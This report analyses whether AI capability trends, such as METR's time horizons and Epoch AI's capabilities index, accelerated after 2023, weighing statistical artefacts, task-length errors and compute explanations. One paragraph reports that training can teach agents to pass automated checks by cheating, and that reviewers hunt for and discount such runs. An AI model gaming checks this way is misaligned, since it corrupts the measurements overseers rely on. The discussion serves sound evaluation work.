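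Epoch AI later updated the ECI comparison with data accessed in September 2026. It fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting models of other kinds. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other line rises 6. In September 2024, where the lines overlap, the reasoning line is about 4.7 points higher, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate. By June 2026, it is about 18 points above an extension of the other line. The initial gap accounts for about 5 of those points and the steeper slope for about 13.

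The slower slope for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, as it does in the fits to METR's data. In Epoch AI's figures, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the next year. A least-squares line through the nine non-reasoning record-holders from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises about 10.8 points a year. Compared with that line, reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast, but the jump is still about 5 points.

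The difference in level between the two groups is fairly robust, but the difference in slope is much less so. Starting with Claude 3 Opus is a choice made with hindsight, because it leaves out a slow year. Even so, the ECI frontier among models that Epoch AI does not class as reasoning models was already rising quickly in 2024, which agrees with the breakpoint searches that favour spring 2024.

### How a jump can look like a bend

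A one-time jump in horizons can produce convincing but false evidence that the trend has become steeper. Suppose that horizons double every seven months, that companies release models at even intervals over 24 months, and that one new technique triples horizons at the midpoint. The underlying growth rate stays the same, but every later model has a horizon three times as long as it otherwise would, so a single line fitted to all the models is too steep.

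The size of the tilt is easy to calculate. For many evenly spaced releases over T months, with a jump of J doublings in the middle, the least-squares slope is:

fitted slope = true slope + 1.5 × J/T

The true slope is 1/7, or 0.143 doublings a month. A threefold jump is log₂ 3, or 1.58 doublings, and adds 1.5 × 1.58/24, or 0.099, to the fitted slope. This brings the fitted slope to 0.242 doublings a month, a doubling time of about 4.1 months. With only ten releases, the fitted doubling time is 4.3 months. Both are close to the doubling time METR reports for the period since 2023.

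The usual measures of fit would not reveal the error. The line in this example has an R² of about 0.95, and models typically fall 0.4 doublings, or roughly 30%, from it. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 on TH1 extended about a factor of two in each direction, so measurement error could easily hide the step.

The forecaster who suggested in August 2025 that o3 had been a one-time bump was describing this situation. That was a reasonable reading at the time, because growth on TH1 from o3 to GPT-5 was close to the old rate. However, the rise at o3 was much less than threefold. o3's horizon was 1.7 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on TH1 and twice as long on TH1.1. Growth at the old rate would have multiplied the horizon by 1.18 over the 51 days between the two releases, so o3's horizon was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the old trend implied.

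A 1.7-fold jump in the middle of a 24-month window would shorten the apparent doubling time from seven months to 5.2 months, and the same jump in a 12-month window would shorten it to 4.2 months. The o3 jump could therefore explain fast growth measured over a single year around o3's release, but only part of a fall in the doubling time to four months measured over two years.

Models released since then allow a more direct check. If o3 was a one-time jump, a line fitted from o3 onward should have the old slope, because the jump lies at or before its first point. A least-squares line through the six TH1.1 record-holders from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 has a doubling time of 132 days. This favours a lasting change, but the 95% interval calculated from the scatter of those six points runs from about 84 to 310 days, which includes the old doubling time of 212 days. Without Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon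 METR could measure only roughly, the doubling time is 166 days and the interval is wider.

The estimated horizon of the early version of Claude Mythos Preview is also evidence against a return to the old rate, since it was well above what seven-month doubling from o3 would have produced. On the ECI, the trend line for reasoning models starts after the first jump and rises at 14 points a year until June 2026. A single jump at either o1-preview or o3 does not explain growth that stayed this fast for so long.

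A series of smaller jumps could explain an apparent change in the trend. If companies find a new technique every few months and each one raises horizons by half, the chart will look the same as one with a steeper slope, and no test on release dates can distinguish the two. The difference matters mainly for forecasts, because the discoveries may stop.

The speed-up may also be real but temporary. A commenter looking at METR's 80% horizons saw near-stagnation after GPT-4, rapid growth while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the old slope, at a higher level, after o3. Fitting that pattern requires two breakpoints and six free parameters, but TH1.1 has only fourteen record-setting models from GPT-4 onwards.

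### What so few models can establish

Seven of those fourteen models come from OpenAI, six from Anthropic and one from Google. They are closely related, because OpenAI built o1-preview, o1 and o3 in quick succession with similar methods, and competitors adopted reasoning training within months. If a particular technique puts one model above the trend, the next few will probably be above it too.

Standard BIC assumes that each model's distance from the trend is independent of its neighbours'. When neighbouring errors are similar, a run of high points looks like a change of slope, and the test overstates the evidence for one. As a rough guide, if neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, 17 models would estimate an average about as precisely as six independent ones. In Epoch AI's breakpoint fit to the ECI, the improvement in fit would then shrink from 9.2 to about 3, less than the penalty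 of about 3.5 for two extra parameters. A moderate correlation would therefore be enough for BIC to prefer the single line, though the actual correlation is unknown.

Selecting only record-holders creates further dependence among the data points, because a model whose horizon is overestimated by chance raises the threshold that later models must pass to enter the dataset. METR also does not measure every important release, because it has limited staff and sometimes prioritizes models that matter for risk assessments. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

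METR's horizons, the ECI and the mathematics index use different tasks, so a few faulty tasks in one suite would not produce a speed-up in all three. But they cover many of the same models, with the same release dates. If o1 and o3 came out unusually early or were unusually good, all three measures would show it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The data are good enough to reject a single constant trend for the frontier in programming and mathematics since 2023. Held-out forecasts, breakpoint fits and the high horizons of early 2026 all suggest that the trend changed. The size of the change is uncertain, ranging from about a third to a factor of three on the ECI, and the data can't date it to within a year. Results from more models will narrow the estimate of the current slope, but they won't provide a second case of the industry switching to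 reasoning models, because all the leading companies switched at about the same time.

All of these tests also assume that a doubling of the horizon represents the same improvement at every length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI systems as the time they take humans increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, and the record horizon rose through most of that range in 2024.

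## Whether the test suite itself could produce the speed-up

An error in METR's task lengths changes the growth rate only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. Suppose every recorded human time is three times too long. Every horizon is then three times too long, every point on the log chart sits 1.58 doublings too high, and the slope is unaffected. An error that grows with task length behaves differently. Suppose that a task of true length T goes into the record as:

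recorded length = c × T^γ

On a log scale, c moves the whole line up or down and γ multiplies its slope. With γ at 1.5, a true doubling time of 212 days would appear as 141 days. If γ is above 1 but the same at every task length, the line is too steep from 2019 onwards but still straight. γ creates a bend only if it is larger at the task lengths that frontier models have recently passed through than at shorter ones.

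On TH1.1, the record time horizon rose from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) in 986 days, which is 6.3 doublings. Doubling every 212 days would have produced 4.7. For the test suite to account for the whole difference, METR would have to have overestimated the length of five-hour tasks by a factor of about 3.2 relative to four-minute ones. If the comparison starts from GPT-4o, which leaves out the slow first year, the factor is between 8 and 9.

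Several well-known complaints about the chart concern only how long the horizons are, not how fast they grow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR ignores how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and so overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. Moss adds that correcting this would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it would move all the points together.

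Errors that vary with task length distort the recent trend more than the long-term one. In its January note, METR argued that even these errors would barely affect the doubling time, since the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. This is a good argument for the trend since 2019, because an error that builds up to a factor of three across that full range accounts for only 12% of the doublings. Across the 80-fold range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, an error of the same size accounts for 25%. METR concedes a related point from Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, in the same note: most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so systematically misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

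### Difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's success curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using the equation:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is the system's ability, and β is a steepness common to all systems. The function f converts the time a task takes a human into the task's difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces. It can be steep in some stretches and flat in others, but it never falls.

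Their fuller model uses item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the same set of answers. Each task's difficulty is made up of f, an effect shared by its family of similar tasks, and an individual deviation. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs by the same agent to agree. In METR's data, 83% of these sets of runs were all passes or all failures, while a model that treated runs as independent predicted about 60%.

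Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both spline models beat the straight-line version on all twelve accuracy scores, and much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

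Frontier models crossed most of this flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, as the record on TH1 rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4 to 39 minutes with o1. If ability improved at a constant rate, the horizon should rise quickly through the flat stretch, which could look like a speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian do not draw this conclusion, challenge the exponential growth, or discuss a change in its rate. The explanation is an inference from their curve, and it has two problems.

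The timing is one reason to doubt that a flat stretch in the test suite produced the speed-up. A flat stretch should cause a one-time jump in the horizon, after which growth returns to its old pace. But from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon kept doubling about every 115 days on TH1.1, even though it was above 30 minutes the whole time and so past the flat stretch. Growth was also slow in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when the horizon was inside the flat stretch and should have grown easily.

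METR's published horizons also hardly reflect the flat stretch. METR fits one curve to an agent's results on tasks of every length, so tasks of a few seconds and of several hours also help determine the horizon of a model like GPT-4o. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates α, which don't pass through f, and rescaled them to match METR's chart. The two agreed with an R² of 0.996, which leaves a typical gap of perhaps 10 to 20% between a rescaled ability and a horizon. METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of their ability estimates, and a speed-up that appears on both can't come mainly from converting ability into minutes.

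The flat stretch makes the date of any break harder to trust. The breakpoint searches on METR's data mostly placed the break in spring 2024, when the record time horizon was between 4 and 11 minutes on TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's in this range, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

### Errors in the human times

In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) published the most direct test of the human completion times, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The analysis included uncertainty in the recorded times, which had been treated as exact, when estimating the horizons and the trend. It did this for tasks with few successful attempts, tasks where people had failed, and tasks where METR had only an estimate.

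The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. Even if the increase were 28% for the earliest models and 47% for the latest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the trend.

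ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to do so. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and γ is below one. This bias would usually hide growth, because with representative people the late horizons would be longer and the doubling time shorter.

Averaging only successful attempts has a similar effect. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan worried that this compresses the range of difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long as people multiplying two-digit numbers, though far fewer people can solve the equation. David Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives two more causes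 of compression. People could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and METR mostly cut them off at about eight hours, so the slowest people on the longest tasks had no successful times to average.

These biases could still produce a bend if they affected only tasks up to a certain length. METR's staff estimates aren't drawn only from people who succeeded, so they may not run short as measured times may. In that case, recorded task lengths would rise more sharply where estimates replace measurements. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks lack a usable human time, and these are concentrated among the longer tasks. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

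Random noise in METR's estimates of task length can also inflate the longest tasks, because tasks that METR overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. In that paper, Alexander Barry tried to remove the effect with a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons rise, and extrapolates back to no noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, with very wide uncertainty. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

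METR also varied other choices in the analysis. The table gives the resulting horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and the implied doubling time since o1. The horizon for o1 stays at 38 minutes throughout.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | Doubling time since o1 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 h | 101 days |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | 112 days |
| Task lengths corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 119 days |
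| Public tasks removed | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Public tasks removed, lengths corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 139 days |

If horizons had kept doubling every 212 days after o1, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of only about two and a half hours. The lowest figure in the table is twice that. These corrections greatly reduce the most recent horizons, but most of the speed-up since o1 remains.

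An agent's horizon can fall when its results on short tasks improve. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR's old regularization penalty also flattened the curve. It tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which steepened the trend, but removing it cut recent horizons by at most 20%, or a third of a doubling.

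### What changing the tasks did to the slope

The measured growth rate changed when METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. METR estimated horizons on both suites for ten record-holders, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A least-squares line through these ten gives a doubling time of about 161 days on TH1 and 137 days on TH1.1. Because the models and release dates are the same, the difference comes from the tasks and from METR's re-estimation of the results. This difference makes up most of the drop in doubling time, from 165 to 131 days, that METR reported for models since 2023.

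The slope rose because the early models' horizons fell and the later models' horizons rose. GPT-4o's fell by about a third, while GPT-5's rose by more than half. Adding long tasks can easily make the slope steeper. If GPT-5 passes more of them than its old curve predicted, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time increases. GPT-4 fails nearly all of them, as its old curve predicted, so its horizon hardly changes.

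Removing faulty tasks can also steepen the measured trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on the new suite, notes that METR removed flawed tasks as well as adding longer ones. If a long task was so broken that no agent could pass it, removing it helps only the agents that might have passed a working version. In that case, the steeper slope is more accurate, and TH1 understated the growth.

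The change of test suite cannot account for most of the speed-up, because the speed-up also appears on TH1. The doubling time on TH1 is 161 days, well below 212. Excluding GPT-4 shortens it to 120 days, compared with 96 on TH1.1. The choice of suite changes the recent doubling time by 15 to 20%, much less than the choice of starting model does.

Having few long tasks could matter more, because the resulting errors would affect many models at once. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where 2025's models were setting records. The tasks' topics are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. If those tasks were easy for their length, or close to what companies train on, they would improve the results of every 2025 model without affecting those from 2023. Readers replied that six years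 of earlier data and similar trends in other datasets also support the trend, but neither is strong evidence about growth in 2025 alone.

If the fast growth had come from a chance selection of tasks, the larger TH1.1 suite should have brought the 2025 horizons back towards the old trend, but most of them rose. This is only a partial check because TH1.1 shares many tasks with the earlier suite, and because new tasks of the same kind would be just as close to what companies train on.

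Near the top of the test suite's range, an estimate can depend heavily on a single task. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concludes that nobody knows whether the acceleration of the preceding few months was real or a statistical artefact. That conclusion is fair for early 2026, but it doesn't apply to the growth from o1 to GPT-5, which METR measured well inside the suite's range.

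Cheating by agents is another error that could grow over time, since training that rewards passing a check may also teach models to pass it by cheating. METR's reviewers look for such runs with the help of language models and keyword searches and count them as failures, so only missed cases could inflate the trend. One outside analyst found that solving 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the reviewers must have missed cheating in about 10% of all runs by the latest models for it to explain the 1.7 extra doublings since GPT-4. That seems unlikely with this much checking, but fewer missed cases could still distort a comparison of two neighbouring models.

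Suites with longer tasks will bring back the problem of relying on estimated human times. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to it. Newsroom America describes the tasks added in TH2 as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line with log time on such tasks, so a future bend in the horizon trend could come from a range of task lengths where difficulty barely rises or rises steeply.

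### Witkin's case against the chart

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the broadest criticism of METR's data and thinks the chart can't be fixed. One complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. They are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize a single mistake and take place in environments that don't change. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

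METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Horizons are therefore a limited guide to how well agents would do ordinary jobs. Messiness could also affect the growth rate if models had improved faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, which is plausible given what companies can train on. METR found similar but noisier trends on various subsets of its tasks, which is some evidence against such uneven improvement. Even if improvement was uneven, the speed-up on clean software tasks would be real, but it would apply to a narrower range of tasks than the chart suggests.

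Witkin's criticism of the human times is more relevant to the slope. METR recruited its 140 timed engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, paid them by the hour, and got about three successful times per task. Defenders of the chart usually reply that such flaws inflate all the times alike, but Witkin argues that specialists would finish long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did and could not save much time on short ones. If so, using specialists' times would narrow the gap between long and short tasks and lengthen the doubling time.

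This mechanism could be large enough to produce the speed-up. METR's maintainers resolved issues in their own code more than 3.2 times as fast as its contractors did, and a factor of 3.2 would remove the speed-up since GPT-4. But the specialists' advantage would have to grow by that factor between four-minute tasks and five-hour tasks. If it grew evenly from the shortest tasks to the longest, correcting for it would slow the whole trend since 2019 and leave much of the difference between the periods.

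Some of Witkin's other evidence implies the opposite correction. METR watched recordings of its engineers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25 to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If half of a ten-minute task is overhead, the real work takes five minutes, but subtracting the same five minutes from a five-hour task hardly changes its length. Removing the overhead would therefore lower the horizons of models like GPT-4o and make growth since 2024 look faster.

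Witkin also suspects that many solutions were in the models' training data. Almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in TH1 carried some risk of this, by a count of the task families that could be identified. When METR removed the public tasks from TH1.1, a model's 50% horizon usually changed by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because it did so well on the few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

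Other benchmarks with similar trends are weaker support than they seem. In an exchange on Transformer, Witkin pointed out that many of their human times are also guesses and that AI companies tune their models for all of them, which is a reasonable objection to treating them as independent confirmation. In ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis, including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, far from the enormous intervals Witkin expected, but the reanalysis can't correct for an unrepresentative group of people.

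### Whether the horizon and the ECI share an artefact

A second critic doubts that AI ability can be measured on a scale with equal intervals, where each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree is the same change in temperature. Test scores usually show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. If the critic is right, whether progress sped up depends on the choice of scale, because stretching or squeezing the axis can turn any rising curve into a straight line.

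The critic argues that human time may not be an exception, even though an hour is always the same length. The time people need may rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a task that takes ten times as long need not require ten times the ability. Treating minutes as a direct measure of ability also leads to strange conclusions. The horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which would make that one version update a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

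This limits claims about ability in general more than claims about horizons. The task length that agents complete half the time is a defined quantity, so whether it began to double faster has an answer even if ability has no natural unit. The claim that AI itself began to improve faster needs support from several measures that agree and don't share the same fault. The critic argues that METR's horizon and the ECI may not meet this condition.

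The test suite could produce an apparent speed-up if its longer tasks have higher discrimination, meaning they separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones more sharply. METR's suite combines single-step SWAA tasks with multi-step HCAST tasks. If a task has 50 steps and one failure ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 61%. On a single-step task, the same improvement adds only one percentage point. Steady progress would therefore look slow while models were working through the SWAA tasks and faster once they reached HCAST. In METR's data, the share of tasks solved starts to rise faster at about 25%, close to where the SWAA tasks run out.

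The ECI may have a similar problem, because its growth sped up at about the time when many new benchmarks appeared, most of them testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination separately, which should correct for this, but it assumes that every benchmark's success curve has the same basic shape. The critic doubts that assumption, and adds that filling the index with reasoning tests gives more weight to what reasoning models do best.

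The seam between SWAA and HCAST can explain only part of the pattern in METR's chart. SWAA tasks take people 30 seconds at most, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, so the seam could make growth before GPT-4 look too slow compared with growth after it. It is a poor explanation for why growth was slow in the year after GPT-4 and fast from mid-2024, because the record horizon was within HCAST's range throughout. Kwa and colleagues' early estimate of a doubling time of about three months for 2024 models did not use SWAA.

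The case against the ECI is harder to settle. WeirdML V2 is the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that shows no speed-up. It is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so the result fits the critic's explanation. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation, that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. The critic calls the evidence for a shared artefact far from conclusive. A better test would follow a fixed set of tasks, chosen before 2024, many of which 2026 models still fail, but few benchmarks from that time remain hard enough.

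## Reinforcement learning against pretraining scale as the cause

If reinforcement learning made horizons grow faster, growth should have sped up when companies began to train with it heavily. The three estimated dates for the speed-up fit that only loosely. The outside analysts' date for METR's horizons and Epoch AI's date for the ECI both fall in spring 2024, about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI's date for METR's horizons is in October, shortly after that release.

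### Fast growth before o1-preview

Models that did not reason at length were already improving quickly in 2024. On TH1, METR estimates a horizon of 9 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May, and 29 minutes for the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, which is one doubling every 98 days. The reasoning model o1-preview came out between them with a horizon of 22 minutes, only four minutes longer than that of the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the October version overtook it within six weeks. If long chains of thought caused the faster growth, something else must explain why horizons grew this fast without them.

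Much of the growth in 2024 may have been a return to the old trend. Horizons had barely grown in the fourteen months after GPT-4, so GPT-4o was far below that trend. The table compares the TH1 horizon of each of nine leading models with the horizon expected by the same date if GPT-4's 5.4 minutes had doubled every 212 days.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | TH1 horizon | Old trend from GPT-4 |
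|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 9 min | 22 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 18 min | 24 min |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 min | 32 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | No | 29 min | 37 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 min | 42 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 54 min | 55 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 92 min | 65 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 137 min | 94 min |
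| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 min | 135 min |

By this comparison, o3 was the first model to rise above the old trend. On TH1.1, where GPT-4's horizon is shorter, o1 was the first, with a horizon of 38 minutes against the trend's 32 or so. Either way, every model above the trend is a reasoning model, and the first came after o1-preview. This fits the reinforcement learning explanation much better than a break in spring 2024 does.

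The weakness of this answer is that it depends on GPT-4's horizon, which has a 95% interval of 2.5 to 10 minutes. Starting from 2.5 minutes, the old trend would have reached only 17 minutes by October 2024, and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been well above it. A recovery would also need a cause other than training in long reasoning, because the horizons of ordinary models tripled in five months without it.

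The cause could also have been a different kind of reinforcement learning. A developer can reward a model for passing tests without training it to write a long chain of thought, and some observers suspected at the time that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores give this some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 1.2 points above GPT-4o on the ECI but had twice its horizon, while o1-preview was 7 points above GPT-4o and had 2.4 times its horizon. Reinforcement learning on code would make a model much better at software tasks than at everything else, but so would better pretraining data on software or worked examples of agents completing tasks.

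The public evidence doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning or pretraining scale was the cause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Epoch AI that the model cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. This rules out a larger, undisclosed model as the source of its abilities, but not reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) mentions supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer rather than success on checkable tasks.

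The timing therefore counts against long reasoning as the only cause. It fits the broader claim that rewards for checkable work drove the speed-up and that some companies began using them before September 2024. But that claim is hard to refute from the timing, because undisclosed training could explain almost any early improvement. Epoch AI adds that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other, so even an exact date for the speed-up would not separate their effects.

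### The compute behind the record-setting models

The main alternative explanation is that companies pretrained larger models. The largest training runs kept growing by about five times a year, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the largest models were often not the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of five times a year over that period would have meant more than fifty times as much.

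GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier and was OpenAI's largest model at the time. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI put its effort into post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, on a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each new GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue this pattern.

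The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, in units of 10²⁴ operations, alongside METR's TH1 horizons. It leaves out GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus because Epoch AI inferred their compute from their benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to test whether compute explains scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | TH1 horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.0019 | 2 sec |
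| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 5 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27 | 18 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 18 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 34 | 54 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 110 min |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 42 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 137 min |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute doubled 13.4 times and the horizon doubled 7.1 times, or about 0.5 horizon doublings per doubling of compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute doubled about 1.7 times and the horizon 4.7 times, or about 2.8 horizon doublings per doubling of compute. GPT-5's compute is very uncertain, ranging from 20 to 200 in the table's units. Even at the top of that range, the horizon doubled 1.4 times per doubling of compute, nearly three times the rate from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

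Comparisons between models of about the same age support the same conclusion. Grok 4 used perhaps seven or eight times as much compute as GPT-5, but its horizon was shorter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and had a horizon eight times as long, and Epoch AI believes that its post-training resembled o3's. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, used a sixth of GPT-4's compute and had a horizon more than three times as long. Much of the gain in efficiency since GPT-4 clearly came from something other than reinforcement learning, such as better data and model designs.

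As Epoch AI notes, a company may also use a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, which makes it unclear which model's compute to count. Amodei denied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained this way, but it remains possible for most other models. Larger pretraining runs could therefore have contributed more to the frontier than the table suggests.

### How fast reinforcement learning grew

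The compute used for reinforcement learning started from a very small base. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By one estimate, companies could then increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. OpenAI said it used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

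Growth this fast in reinforcement learning compute adds little to total training compute at first. Suppose that reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase brings it to 10% and makes the whole run only about 9% larger. A second tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining and nearly doubles the run, and any further scaling adds substantially to the total. Epoch AI puts o3 at about 10%, and a slide from Grok 4's launch implied that xAI had reached 100%. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, one would therefore expect total training compute to stay flat at least until mid-2025.

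The step from o1 to o3 gives a rough estimate of the effect of the extra training. The TH1 horizon grew 2.35-fold, or 1.23 doublings. If both models have the same base model and the whole gain came from reinforcement learning, each doubling of reinforcement learning compute added 0.37 doublings of the horizon. That is lower than the 0.5 per doubling of training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, although the older figure also includes four years of better algorithms. Reinforcement learning differed in that its compute doubled faster and at lower cost. Tenfold growth every four months is one doubling every 37 days, while fivefold growth a year is one every 157 days.

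This supports a modified version of one of the two mechanisms that Kwa and colleagues had in mind. Companies could double reinforcement learning compute four times as often as pretraining compute, which was enough to make horizons grow faster even if each doubling lengthened them no more than a doubling of pretraining compute did. They could do so only while reinforcement learning remained a small part of the total cost.

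### When horizon growth follows compute growth

The most explicit theory linking horizons to compute comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the 50% horizon and C is the compute for a training run. A is the quality of the algorithms, as a multiplier on C, and E is the compute for experiments. The second equation describes how experiments produce better algorithms. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much adding experiments helps.

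Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Any other starting rate drifts towards that one, within months at recent rates of compute growth. Writing g for a growth rate, the model then gives:

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + (λ/β) × g(E)]

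The factor γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute when the algorithms stay the same. If a company splits its research compute between experiments and training runs in fixed proportions, compute for both grows at the same rate and horizon growth is a constant multiple of that rate, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues found that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

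They checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, one company trained models of several sizes by nearly the same method. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families. Most of these horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The families also contain no reasoning models, so the check covers only the effect of scale under the older kind of training.

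A bend in the horizon trend is a serious problem for the theory, because its proof that γ is constant relies on horizons having grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If the doubling time fell from 212 days to 131, the exponential growth rate of horizons rose by a factor of 1.6, and that of research compute should have done the same. Compute and horizons had each grown about 3.3-fold a year in the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues plotted, so compute would have had to start growing 6.9-fold a year.

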